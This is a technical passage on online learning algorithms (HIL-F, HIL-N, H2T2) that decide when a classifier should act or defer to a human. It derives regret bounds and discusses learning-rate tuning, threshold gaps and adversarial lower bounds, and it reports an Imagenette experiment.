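The proof tracks the total weight W, which is the sum of all the rectangles. W starts at 1. After n rounds it can be neither very small nor very large, and these two limits together bound the regret.

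Let L be the total cost of the best fixed threshold and C the learner's expected total cost. The best threshold lies in an interval whose weight is e^(−ηL). The length of that interval is at least λmin, the threshold gap, which here means the length of the shortest interval, counting the pieces next to 0 and 1. W is at least as large as this one rectangle, so

ln W ≥ −ηL − ln(1/λmin)

For the upper limit, consider how W changes in one round. It shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × cost) over all thresholds. If all thresholds had the same cost, this factor would be exactly e^(−η × cost). When the costs differ, the average is a little larger. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities that stay within a known range, limits the excess when costs lie between 0 and 1:

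ln(W after / W before) ≤ −η × (the learner's expected cost in that round) + η²/8

The 8 has a simple origin. The excess is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the cost across thresholds, and a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Adding up n rounds gives

ln W ≤ −ηC + nη²/8

The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Putting them together and dividing by η gives the regret bound of Moothedath and colleagues:

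C − L ≤ ln(1/λmin)/η + nη/8

The sequence of cases can be arbitrary because the proof uses no relation between scores and outcomes. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues get the guarantee for H2T2 by applying the same argument to pairs of thresholds.

The term ln(1/λmin)/η is the price of finding the right interval, and it falls as the learning rate rises. The term nη/8 is the price of reacting to each round's outcome, and it rises with the learning rate. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

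η = √(8 ln(1/λmin)/n), which gives a regret of at most √(n ln(1/λmin)/2)

Some classifiers, such as the small MobileNet, output scores in steps of 1/256. With λmin at 1/256 and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.067 and the regret is at most about 167, or 0.017 per round. In the example where one unit of cost was 20 minutes of human time, this is about 20 seconds per case. Over only 100 rounds, the bound is 0.17 per round, which is more than half the cost of a question when β is 0.3. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a system that will handle only a few dozen cases.

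The square root is unavoidable when the score gives no information about whether the answer is right. In that case, Chattopadhyay, Sutar and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference*, no learner can have regret that grows more slowly than √(n log N), where N is the number of distinct scores.

### Setting the learning rate

A learning rate ten times too large or too small makes one of the two terms ten times larger and the other ten times smaller. In the example, each term is about 83, so either error raises the bound to about 841, but the two errors lead to quite different behaviour.

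| Learning rate | Weight that acting thresholds lose after one wrong answer | Rounds until a threshold has 100 times the weight of one that costs 0.01 more per round | Regret bound, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 0.7% | 69,000 | 841 |
| 0.067 | 6.4% | 6,900 | 167 |
| 0.67 | 49% | 690 | 841 |

If the learning rate is too small, the weights stay almost equal for a long time and the probability of acting stays close to the score. The learner then acts on about 90% of answers with a score of 0.9, whether nearly all of those answers are right or only half are. An overseer would keep getting questions about the kinds of answers the system usually gets right, while the system acts on wrong answers without asking.

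If the learning rate is too large, a single mistake can halve the weight of a whole group of thresholds, and the learner jumps between thresholds whenever their totals are similar. The overseer gets a burst of questions after a mistake and almost none after a few right answers. As the learning rate grows without bound, the algorithm becomes follow-the-leader.

Whether a large learning rate does harm depends on the data. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) ran several learners for 1,000 rounds on artificial sequences with two options. In one sequence the leader lost every round, and follow-the-leader ended with a regret of about 500. They then changed the costs in the opening round so that the alternating costs that followed never put the other option ahead, and follow-the-leader's regret was 0.5. In a third sequence one option slowly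 pulled ahead, finishing with a total cost of 492 against 508. The learning rate that minimises the worst-case bound, about 0.075, was too low there and led to substantial regret, while follow-the-leader and a learning rate of 1 both did very well.

So the tuned learning rate protects against the hostile sequence. Moothedath and colleagues also found that a somewhat larger learning rate slightly reduced regret on one of their image collections. A stream of ordinary cases is probably closer to the easy sequences than to the hostile one. Content moderation may be different, since spammers adapt to whatever gets through.

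### When the number of cases is unknown

The formula for η contains n, which an operator rarely knows in advance. The simplest solution is the doubling trick, in which the learner restarts after rounds 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so that each block is twice as long as the last, and tunes the learning rate to each block. According to *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), this multiplies a bound that grows like √n by 2 + √2, or about 3.4. The learner also forgets everything at the start of each block, so an overseer would again be asked questions that had seemed settled.

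A learning rate that falls gradually works better. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves that with N candidates and any learning rate η_t that never rises, regret is at most

ln N/η_n + (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_n)/8

Setting η_t = √(4 ln N/t) keeps regret below √(n ln N) for every n, which is √2 times the tuned bound. Moothedath and colleagues instead suggest η_t = 1/√(t + 1), which does not require knowing n or λmin. They omit the analysis, but it can be done with Chernov's inequality when the scores come in equal steps, because the intervals then act as N equal candidates.

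| Learning rate | What the learner must know | Regret bound, 10,000 rounds and 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and tuned | n and the number of steps | 167 |
| √(4 ln N/t) | the number of steps | 235 |
| Doubling trick | the number of steps | 568 |
| 1/√(t + 1) | neither | 579 |

With a changing learning rate, the learner has to recompute every weight as e^(−η_t × total cost) in each round. If it only multiplies the old weight by the latest factor, costs from early rounds, when the learning rate was high, keep counting for more than recent ones, and *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* warns that the guarantee then fails. Cohen and Mannor's pseudocode multiplies the old weights, although the theorem they cite for its regret is about recomputed weights.

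The learning rate can also respond to the data. De Rooij and colleagues designed AdaHedge, which lowers the learning rate only as excess accumulates in the upper half of the proof, the part that Hoeffding's lemma limits. Its regret bound is smaller when the best threshold has a lower total cost. With 256 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 134 if that total cost is 500, and about 78 if it is 100. However, a few difficult early rounds can lower the learning rate and spread out the weights, which causes more excess to accumulate and lowers the learning rate further. A second algorithm, FlipFlop, avoids this by alternating between AdaHedge and follow-the-leader, and its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow-the-leader, plus 4.64.

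Outcomes may also arrive in batches, for example when someone checks a day's decisions in the evening. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) studies batches of unknown size, where the regret bound depends on the sum of the squared batch lengths. For 10,000 outcomes, this sum is 10,000 if they arrive singly and a million if they arrive in batches of 100, so a bound that grows with the square root of the sum becomes ten times larger. The algorithm guesses the sum, sets the learning rate based on the guess, and lowers the rate when the actual sum exceeds the guess.

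### Why the offloading cost drops out

The bound for HIL-F doesn't contain the offloading cost β, as Moothedath and colleagues observe in an appendix. Their proof uses only the fact that every cost lies between 0 and 1, which is true whether β is low or high.

This makes the bound simple but rather loose. In any one round there are only two possible costs, β for deferring and either 0 or 1 for acting. They differ by β if the answer is right and by 1 − β if it is wrong. Hoeffding's lemma allows for the narrower range, so the same proof works with n replaced by

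(number of right answers) × β² + (number of wrong answers) × (1 − β)²

in the term nη/8. For a system that is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, with β at 0.3, this sum is 1,300. A learning rate tuned to it reduces the regret bound from 167 to about 60. An operator who roughly knows the system's error rate can therefore use a larger learning rate than the standard formula gives.

Because the bound doesn't depend on β, it can also be uninformative when β is very small, such as when an overseer can check a case in a few seconds. Deferring all 10,000 cases has a total offloading cost of 10,000β, and its regret can't be higher than that. If β is 0.01, this is 100, which is already below the bound of 167.

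Moothedath and colleagues find the same bound for a server that sometimes errs, and so for a fallible human. Their proof requires costs of at most 1, so the bound holds if the learner assigns every deferral the effective cost from before, β + δγ, and that cost is at most 1. Adding the cost of each human error as it happens would break the proof, because a single deferral could then cost 4.3 in the earlier example where a human error cost 4.

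### Cheap abstention and a weaker benchmark

The cost of asking matters far more in a closely related problem. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, consider N predictors that each answer every yes-or-no question. The learner sees their answers and says yes, says no, or abstains at a cost c. It learns the true answer in every round, even when it abstains. The benchmark is the best single predictor, which cannot abstain.

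If c is below 1/2, the learner's regret is at most

ln N / (2(1 − 2c))

however many rounds there are. With 256 predictors and c at 0.3, that is about 7. Without abstention, the bound for 10,000 rounds is 167 and keeps growing. At c = 0.49, barely cheaper than a coin flip, it is still only about 139. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor when c is between 1/4 and 1/2.

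The algorithm again uses exponential weights, with a learning rate of 2(1 − 2c). It adds up the weight behind yes and the weight behind no. If the minority answer has a share s of the total weight, the algorithm abstains with probability 2s and otherwise gives the majority answer. It therefore always abstains when the weight is evenly split, and never abstains when all the weight is behind one answer.

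Suppose 40% of the weight is behind no, the rest is behind yes, and the truth is yes. A learner that follows a predictor drawn at random by weight has an expected cost of 0.4. The abstaining learner abstains with probability 0.8, at a cost of 0.3, and otherwise answers yes, so its expected cost is 0.24. If the truth is no, its wrong answers add 0.2, for a total of 0.44 instead of 0.6. Abstaining lowers the expected cost by 0.16 in both cases, and in general by (1 − 2c)s, where c is the cost of abstaining and s is the share of the weight behind the less popular answer.

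This saving cancels the term nη/8. That term arises because the weighted average of e^(−η × cost) exceeds its ideal value when the predictors disagree, by an amount roughly proportional to s(1 − s). The learner abstains, and so makes the saving, exactly when the predictors disagree. As long as η is at most 2(1 − 2c), the saving is at least as large as the excess in every round, and only ln N/η remains. The learning rate also no longer has to be small, so the learner finds the best predictor quickly.

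The result partly holds when the penalty for abstaining, c, varies between rounds, as it would if the human were sometimes busy. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show that the η/8 term then returns only for rounds in which c is too high for the chosen learning rate. If c is 0.3 in 9,000 of 10,000 rounds and almost 0.5 in the rest, a suitable learning rate gives a bound of about 53.

None of this applies to HIL-F, because its benchmark may also defer. No offloading cost, however low, could make its regret stop growing. Suppose every case has the same score and each answer is wrong with probability exactly β, independently of the others. Acting and deferring then have the same expected cost, so every learner has an expected total cost of nβ over n rounds. But the actual number of errors will often be somewhat below nβ, and the benchmark, which is chosen in hindsight, then acts on every case. This makes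 its expected total cost lower than the learner's by about 0.4 × √(nβ(1 − β)). The difference is about 18 for 10,000 rounds and β = 0.3, and it grows like √n.

We therefore can't tell which learner serves an overseer better by comparing a regret of 7 in one problem with a regret of 167 in the other. On the eight earlier cases, never deferring had a cost of 4 and the best threshold had a cost of 2.2. Always deferring would have a regret of −1.6 against a benchmark that isn't allowed to defer, even though its cost is higher than the best threshold's.

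Cortes and colleagues study a setting where abstaining hides the true label and the benchmark may also abstain. Their algorithm, EXP3-ABS, has a regret of at most √(2(c² + 1)n ln K) over n rounds with K candidates, where c is the loss for abstaining. With 256 candidates, 10,000 rounds and c at 0.3, the bound is about 348. Lowering c from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the bound by only about 10%.

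## How the gap between thresholds enters the guarantee

In HIL-F, an interval of thresholds begins with a weight equal to its length. If the best thresholds form a short interval, they start with little weight, and the learner needs longer to favour them. The regret bound contains the threshold gap λmin because it allows for the worst case, in which the best interval is also the shortest. (The accuracy gap Δ, which belongs to a later section, is a distance between error rates and has nothing to do with this spacing.)

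### The length of the winning interval

On the eight cases from the first section, the best thresholds lie in an interval of length 0.15, between 0.50 and 0.65. The shortest intervals, such as the one between 0.35 and 0.40, have length 0.05, so λmin is 0.05. The bound depends on the logarithm of the length, and ln(1/0.15) is about 1.9 while ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. If the same eight cases recur for 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 97 with the best interval's length and 122 with λmin. The best interval isn't known in advance, but a learning rate tuned to λmin still guarantees a regret of at most about 100 here.

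*A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) addresses the same issue for any large set of options. It measures regret against the best-performing fraction ε of the options. For thresholds, ε corresponds to the length of the winning interval. Its algorithm, NormalHedge, has no learning rate to tune, and its regret bound holds for every ε at once, which ordinary exponential weights cannot achieve.

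A short winning interval often does little harm, because slightly higher thresholds are nearly as good. Raising the best threshold by w defers the k cases whose scores lie in that range, and each adds at most β to the cost. All the thresholds in the range therefore have a total cost of at most L + βk, where L is the cost of the best one, and together they start with a weight of w. The earlier proof then gives, for any w that fits below 1,

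C − L ≤ ln(1/w)/η + nη/8 + βk

where C is again the learner's expected total cost.

The condition that w fits below 1 matters for the policy of always deferring, which needs a threshold above the highest score. If that score is 0.9999, the thresholds that always defer start with a weight of only 0.0001. If a score is exactly 1, no threshold between 0 and 1 defers the case, and HIL-F acts on it every time, however often such answers are wrong. Regret doesn't measure this problem, because the benchmark is limited to the same thresholds. Self-consistency scores reach 1 when all of a language model's answers agree. One fix is to multiply every score by 0.9 first, which reserves the thresholds from 0.9 to 1 for always deferring and adds only about 0.1 to ln(1/λmin).

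### Three kinds of score sequence

How much λmin matters depends on where the scores come from.

| Scores | Shortest gap | ln(1/λmin), 10,000 rounds | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in 8 bits | 1/256 | 5.5 | 167 |
| Independent and uniform | about 1/n² | 18.4 | 303 |
| Each gap half the last | 1/2ⁿ | 6,931 | 5,887 |

With 8-bit scores, the logarithm stays at ln 256 no matter how many cases arrive. Going from 8 to 16 bits makes the gap between thresholds 256 times smaller but raises the bound only by a factor of √2, to about 235.

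The average gap between n independent uniform scores is about 1/n, but the smallest gap is much shorter. There are about n²/2 pairs of scores, and each pair is closer than x with probability about 2x. The expected number of pairs closer than x is about n²x, which reaches one when x is 1/n². The logarithm of 1/x is then about 2 ln n.

Moothedath and colleagues suggest 1/(n + 1) as an estimate of λmin when nothing better is available. For uniform scores, this estimate is about n times too large, but a learning rate based on it raises the bound only from 303 to about 322. In their experiment on Imagenette, where the true λmin was 1/256, using the estimate changed the regret per round by about 0.001.

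Even the bound of 303 is pessimistic, because a range of width 1/10,000 will rarely contain more than ten of the 10,000 scores. With w = 1/10,000, k = 10 and β = 0.3, the inequality above gives a bound of about 218.

Real scores may bunch together in ways nobody knows in advance, which makes an interval's length a poor guide to how many cases fall in it. In *Online Learning with Stochastically Partitioning Experts*, Datta, Moharir and Champati (2025) prove a bound of order √(n ln n) on expected regret for independent scores from any fixed distribution, without λmin. Their algorithm, Hedge-G, ignores lengths. When a new score splits an interval, both pieces get its full weight, so the total weight grows. The score in round t is equally likely to fall into any of the t existing intervals, so it increases the total weight by an average fraction of 1/t. Over n rounds these fractions add up to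 about ln n, which replaces ln(1/λmin). The 1/t average requires the weights to be unrelated to the interval lengths, because if long intervals tended to have large weights, new scores would split heavily weighted intervals more often.

The third row of the table describes an adversary, meaning an opponent who picks cases to hurt the learner. If each gap is half the previous one, ln(1/λmin) is about 0.69n and the regret bound is about 0.59n. This bound is useless when β is 0.3, because always deferring has a total cost of only 0.3n.

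### Why no learner can beat the halving adversary

Every learner has linear regret against this adversary, so a better proof would not help. The adversary keeps track of the thresholds that would have made the right choice in every round so far, deferring each wrong answer and acting on each right one. These thresholds form an interval, and the adversary chooses its midpoint as the next score. It then makes the system's answer wrong with probability β. If the answer is right, the thresholds up to the midpoint remain, and if it is wrong, those above the midpoint remain, so the interval halves in either case.

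For example, the first four scores might be 0.5 (right), 0.25 (wrong), 0.375 (right) and 0.3125 (right). After these four scores, the thresholds above 0.25 and up to 0.3125 have made no mistakes.

Acting and deferring then cost the same on average, so every learner incurs an expected cost of β per round, even under full feedback. A surviving threshold incurs β only when the answer is wrong, which happens with probability β, so its average cost is β² per round. Regret therefore grows by β(1 − β) per round. If β is 0.3, regret grows by 0.21 per round, or 2,100 over 10,000 rounds.

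The Littlestone dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can make either prediction wrong while some rule in the set still makes no mistakes. Blanchard (2024) explains in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* that learning against an unrestricted adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension, and that the thresholds on [0, 1] have an infinite one. Cohen-Addad and Kanade (2016) note in *Online Optimization of Smoothed Piecewise Constant Functions* that learning also fails when an adversary chooses costs that are constant between jumps, which they call arguably the simplest costs that can change abruptly.

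The impossibility depends on whether questions count toward regret. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the learner can ask a mentor, and questions are counted separately from regret. Under additional assumptions, the learner can then learn thresholds on [0, 1] even when an adversary chooses the inputs, and the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

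### Rounding and its price

The halving adversary needs scores with more and more digits, so with 8-bit scores it can halve the interval only eight times. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) points out that the Littlestone dimension of thresholds on N points is log₂ N. Rounding the scores to a grid therefore makes the problem learnable against any adversary.

A learner restricted to a grid of thresholds cannot separate cases in the same cell. If the best exact threshold lies inside a cell, moving it to the cell's upper edge defers some additional cases, each of which adds at most β to the loss. The total increase in loss is therefore at most β times the number of cases in that cell.

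With 10,000 cases spread evenly over the cells and β at 0.3, the two parts of the bound are as follows:

| Cells | Regret bound on the grid | Most that rounding can add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 117.7 | 187.5 | 305.2 |
| 64 | 144.2 | 46.9 | 191.1 |
| 256 | 166.5 | 11.7 | 178.2 |
| 1,024 | 186.2 | 2.9 | 189.1 |

A grid that is too fine is a much smaller mistake than one that is too coarse. The assumption that scores are evenly spread is important here. If an overconfident system scored all its answers between 0.98 and 0.99, a grid of 16 cells would put them all in the same cell, and rounding could add as much as 3,000. Narrower cells near 1 would help.

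In experiments, rounding has raised the average cost by much less than the worst case. Moothedath and colleagues propose treating scores as equal if they are closer than a chosen distance. Over a range of distances, this made their algorithms noticeably faster with a negligible change in average cost. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues varied the precision of the scores for H2T2, which learns two thresholds, and found that the average cost was roughly flat from about 4 bits upward. H2T2 would have to maintain 32,896 pairs of thresholds with 8 bits, compared with 136 with 4 bits. The loss is probably small because the error rate near the best threshold is often close to β, so acting and deferring have about the same cost on those cases.

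### Is the logarithm necessary?

Moothedath and colleagues also state that no learner can guarantee a regret below order √(n ln n). They take this lower bound from the standard problem with N options, where the limit is of order √(n ln N), and set N to the number of intervals, which can reach n + 1. They say it holds "under a general loss function", meaning that each interval can have its own cost in every round. Threshold costs are more restricted, because in a given round all thresholds up to the score have one cost and all thresholds above it have another.

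The restriction makes a large difference. Suppose 10,000 cases have different scores, all known in advance, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.3 whatever its score. With β at 0.3, every learner has an expected total cost of 3,000. If there were 10,000 options with independent costs, each varying as much as the cost of always acting, the lowest total would be about 176 below 3,000. But neighbouring thresholds make the same decision on almost every case, so their totals rise and fall together, and the best threshold's total is only about 37 below 3,000.

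*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) considers learners that know the whole sequence of inputs in advance. Its lower bound on regret is of order √(d × n), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every combination of decisions. For thresholds, d is 1, because no threshold lets the learner act on the lower of two scores and defer the higher. The lower bound is therefore only of order √n, without a logarithmic factor. Moothedath and colleagues derive their limit from the case where all scores are known in advance, but the derivation does not work for threshold costs.

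The logarithm does appear when an adversary chooses the scores along the way. With 256 cells and 10,000 rounds, it can use the halving strategy more slowly:

1. It shows the middle score 1,250 times, making each answer wrong with probability β.
2. It keeps the half of the thresholds that did better on those cases, and moves to the middle of that half.
3. It repeats this until eight blocks have passed and one cell is left.

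In each block, the better half beats the learner by about 0.4 × √(1,250 β(1 − β)) on average. When β = 0.3, the total regret over all blocks is about 52. With the narrower range of costs from the previous section, HIL-F's regret bound on such a sequence is about 76, so no algorithm could improve on that bound by much.

In general, this strategy forces a regret of order √(n log N), the limit quoted earlier from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. With n possible scores, this becomes √(n log n). The rate that Moothedath and colleagues state is therefore correct for thresholds against this adversary, although their argument doesn't prove it. Datta and colleagues also call Hedge-G optimal, but their argument relies on an adversary that can set the cost of each interval separately. It therefore leaves open whether the logarithmic factor is necessary for independent scores with threshold costs.

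### Counting distinct scores

The slow halving strategy uses only eight distinct scores, but it is as hard for the learner, up to a constant factor, as the worst case on a grid of 256 cells. So no bound that depends only on the logarithm of the number of distinct scores seen can hold against an adversary.

The bound can also depend on the number of distinct scores instead of the gap between them. In Hedge-G, each new score at most doubles the total weight, so with N distinct scores, N ln 2 can replace ln(1/λmin), however close together the scores are. For eight scores, this term is ln 256, or about 5.5.

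*Regret Bounds for Online Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (Al Atat, Datta and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this kind for a learner that sees only the outcomes of deferred cases. The regret bound for its algorithm, Hedge-HI, is of order n^(2/3) × N^(1/3), where N is the expected number of distinct scores. If every case has a new score, N equals n and the bound grows in proportion to n, so it guarantees nothing. A second algorithm, Hedge-HI-Restart, replaces N with log N under an additional assumption, and its bound holds with high probability.

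These bounds are most useful for coarse scores. For example, a self-consistency score based on ten answers has at most ten possible values. Because these values are known in advance, the learner can use eleven candidate thresholds with equal starting weights, including one that always defers. The bound then depends on ln 11 (about 2.4) instead of the spacing between scores, and is about 110 for 10,000 rounds.

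### Scores that cannot pile up

Another approach keeps the exact scores but limits how precisely an adversary can place them. *Online Learning* (2011) introduced this setting, called smoothed online learning. In each round, the adversary chooses a probability distribution and the score is a random draw from it. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. If σ is 1, the scores are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears.

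Suppose the base distribution is uniform and σ is 0.01. The adversary can concentrate its scores in as little as a hundredth of the scale. Over 10,000 rounds, a range one millionth wide receives at most one score on average, and rarely more than ten. With w at one millionth, k at 10 and β at 0.3, the inequality from the start of this section gives a regret bound of about 266, compared with 218 for independent uniform scores.

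Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, prove that this works far beyond thresholds. Their bounds replace the Littlestone dimension with the VC dimension and another complexity measure that stays finite for thresholds. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* proves a lower bound of order √(n log(1/σ)) when the VC dimension is 1, so some dependence on σ must remain.

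A learner that doesn't know the base distribution can do much worse. Blanchard gives an algorithm whose regret is of order √(n/σ) when the VC dimension is 1, apart from logarithmic factors, and proves a matching lower bound for some sets of rules. When σ is 0.01, the factor 1/√σ is 10. The slow halving strategy shows why thresholds have this problem too. A base distribution that gives equal probability to 100 successive midpoints lets the adversary choose any of them with σ at 0.01, even though the last midpoints are extremely close together.

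*Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017) defines a sequence of cost functions as (w, k)-dispersed if at most k of them jump within a distance w of the best option. With thresholds, the cost of each case jumps at its score, so k is the number of cases whose scores are within w of the best threshold. The regret of exponential weights is then of order √(n ln(1/w)) + k, which matches the inequality above up to constants.

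An operator can check this condition on past cases by counting the scores just above the threshold that would have been best. If 2,000 of 10,000 scores lie within 0.001 of that threshold and β is 0.3, choosing w = 0.001 could add 600 to the regret bound. If only five of those scores lie within 0.00001, choosing w = 0.00001 instead reduces this addition to 1.5 and raises the rest of the bound only from about 186 to 240.

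## Learning when only deferred decisions are checked

HIL-F can't run under deferral-only feedback, because it needs the outcome of every round, including those in which the learner acts.

Leaving out the missing outcomes makes the learner drift towards acting. Suppose β is 0.3 and every case has a score of 0.5, with half of the answers wrong. The average loss per round is 0.3 for deferring and 0.5 for acting, so the learner should always defer. At the start it defers half the time, so it observes only half of the errors. The thresholds that act then appear to have a loss of 0.25 per round, less than the known 0.3 for deferring. These thresholds gain weight, so the learner defers less often and observes even fewer errors, which lowers the apparent loss of acting further. Eventually it acts on almost every case, and its regret grows by about 0.2 per round.

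### How HIL-N works

HIL-N, the algorithm that Moothedath and colleagues propose for this setting, prevents the drift with forced exploration. It defers some cases at random that it would otherwise have acted on, and it counts each error it finds this way several times over, to stand in for the errors it didn't see. A round goes as follows:

1. The system produces an answer with score p. As in HIL-F, the learner computes q, the share of the total weight on thresholds up to p.
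2. It plans to act with probability q and to defer otherwise.
3. Separately, it draws a random check with probability ε, the exploration rate. A check makes it defer, whatever it planned in step 2.
4. It charges β to every threshold above p, because those thresholds would have deferred.
5. If there was a check and the answer was wrong, it charges 1/ε to every threshold up to p. Otherwise it charges those thresholds nothing.
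6. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × charge). If p is a new score, it also splits the interval that contains p.

The charges only update the weights and don't change what the learner actually pays.

Dividing by ε makes the estimated costs correct on average. A wrong answer should add 1 to the cost of each threshold that would have acted on it. Instead, it adds 1/ε with probability ε, which averages to 1. Suppose the eight cases from the first section recur for 10,000 rounds, and ε is 0.15. The wrong answer at 0.90 then appears 1,250 times. Random checks catch it about 188 times, and each catch adds about 6.7, for a total of about 1,250, with a standard deviation of about 84. If ε were 0.01, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be about 350.

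### Proving the bound

The proof follows the total weight W, as it did for HIL-F, and L and C are again the total costs of the best fixed threshold and of the learner. Let B be what the learner's expected cost would have been without the random checks. A check replaces the cost of acting with β, so it adds at most β, and it happens with probability ε. Therefore

C ≤ B + nβε

The lower limit on W barely changes. The charges to the best threshold add up to L on average, so the average of ln W is at least −ηL − ln(1/λmin).

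For the upper limit, Hoeffding's lemma would be wasteful. A charge can be as high as 1/ε, and the lemma would allow for a swing of that size in every round. The resulting regret bound would be of order n^(3/4). But a charge of 1/ε occurs only with probability ε, so the average squared charge is at most ε × (1/ε)², which is 1/ε. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 makes use of this. On average,

ln(W after / W before) ≤ −η × (the expected cost without checks in that round) + η²/(2ε)

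Adding up n rounds, combining the two limits and dividing by η gives B − L ≤ ln(1/λmin)/η + nη/(2ε). With the cost of the checks, the regret bound is

C − L ≤ nβε + nη/(2ε) + ln(1/λmin)/η

The term nβε accounts for deferrals made only to check whether an answer was right. The term nη/(2ε) accounts for noise. It is 4/ε times as large as the corresponding term for HIL-F, so it grows as checks become rarer. The last term again comes from having to find the right interval of thresholds.

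For a given ε, the best learning rate is √(2ε ln(1/λmin)/n), and the last two terms then add up to √(2n ln(1/λmin)/ε). More checks reduce this sum but raise nβε. The total is smallest when all three terms are equal, which happens at

ε = (ln(1/λmin)/(2nβ²))^(1/3)

and the regret is then at most 3n^(2/3) × (β ln(1/λmin)/2)^(1/3).

Moothedath and colleagues show that if the human can make mistakes, β in the first term becomes the effective price β + δγ from before. Their analysis still assumes that the learner finds out correctly whether the system was right, which is a problem if it finds out from the same human. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the human misjudges 10% of cases, independently of the system. The human will then disagree with the system 14% of the time. If the effective price of deferring is 0.1, the learner should act, because the expected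 cost of acting is 0.05. But that cost appears to be 0.14, so the learner defers everything. Dividing by ε doesn't fix this, because it only corrects for checks that didn't take place.

### How the offloading cost shapes the bound

The bound for HIL-F did not depend on the offloading cost β. The bound for HIL-N does, because the learner gets feedback only when it offloads. As β falls, the exploration rate ε grows as β^(−2/3), while the bound shrinks only as β^(1/3). Halving β multiplies ε by about 1.6 and lowers the bound by about 21%.

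The table assumes 10,000 rounds and scores in steps of 1/256, for which the HIL-F bound is 167.

| β | Exploration rate ε | HIL-N regret bound | Cost of always deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1,550 | 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1,310 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 720 | 500 |

In the last row, the guarantee is useless, because always deferring costs less than the bound and requires no learning. Since the three terms are equal, the whole bound is 3nβε, which exceeds the cost of always deferring, nβ, whenever ε is above 1/3. This happens when

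β < √(27 ln(1/λmin)/(2n))

or about 0.087 in this example. The limit falls as the number of rounds grows. For β = 0.05, the bound becomes informative after about 30,000 rounds, and for β = 0.01, after about 750,000. An overseer who can check a case in seconds would have to wait a long time for this guarantee to mean anything.

As β falls further, the formula for ε reaches 1, and HIL-N defers every case. Setting ε to 1 and solving for β gives √(ln(1/λmin)/(2n)), or about 0.017 here. Moothedath and colleagues give √(√2 × ln(1/λmin)/n) in an appendix, which would be 0.028, but the algebra gives a factor of 1/2 instead of √2. Their conclusion still holds, because always deferring there has a total cost of √(n ln(1/λmin)/2), equal to the HIL-F bound.

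The exploration rate is constant, so the overseer receives as many random checks in the last hundred rounds as in the first hundred. With β at 0.3 and one unit of cost equal to 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, the checks take up to 145 hours over 10,000 rounds.

H2T2, the algorithm with two thresholds, uses the same random checks and has a bound of the same form. However, Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues did not test it with the learning rate from their theorem. For 10,000 rounds and β = 0.3, that rate is about 0.012, but they set η to 1. At that setting, a single miss found by a check cuts the weight of the responsible pairs of thresholds to less than a thousandth of what it was. The regret bound is also higher than the largest possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing at the learning rate that worked well on their data.

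### The Imagenette test

Moothedath and colleagues tested HIL-F and HIL-N on 3,925 photographs from Imagenette, setting β to 0.5 and counting the server's answers as correct. The local classifier was the half-megabyte MobileNet, which got only 43.2% of the images right. Current image models are far more accurate, so the test is now mainly useful for comparing the two learners. They averaged the results over many random orders of the images.

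| Policy | Deferred | Wrong answers acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 2,230 | 0 | 1,115 |
| Best fixed threshold | 2,588 | 303 | 1,597 |
| HIL-F | 2,626 | 304 | 1,617 |
| HIL-N | 3,056 | 191 | 1,719 |
| Always defer | 3,925 | 0 | 1,962.5 |
| Never defer | 0 | 2,230 | 2,230 |

HIL-F had a regret of 20, compared with a bound of 104, and HIL-N had a regret of 122, compared with a bound of 832. Both regrets were far below their bounds because random photographs are much easier than the worst case.

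The random checks account for only about a third of HIL-N's regret. The tuned exploration rate for this test is about 0.14 and HIL-N acted on 869 images, so it must have first chosen to act on about 1,010 and then deferred about 140 of those for a check. These deferrals added about 70 in offloading cost but prevented about 30 errors, so they added about 40 to the regret. The other 80 or so came from the weights, which were still spread over thresholds that deferred more than the best one, which acts on 1,337 images.

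HIL-N acted on 112 fewer wrong answers than the best threshold but asked 468 more questions, or about 4.2 per error avoided. At β = 0.5 this is a bad trade, because an error is worth only two questions. If an error were actually worth more than about 4.2 questions, HIL-N would have been the better policy, despite its higher regret.

HIL-N keeps checking at random even when the best policy is never to defer. Moothedath and colleagues found that it did worse relative to never deferring as the offloading cost β rose. It was also more sensitive to the choice of dataset than HIL-F.

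### Why the slower rate is avoidable

HIL-N does not use most of the feedback it receives. When it defers a case because of its weights rather than a check, the deferral reveals whether the system was right, but step 5 does not use that result. In the Imagenette test, HIL-N received 3,056 outcomes and used only about 555 of them to estimate the cost of acting.

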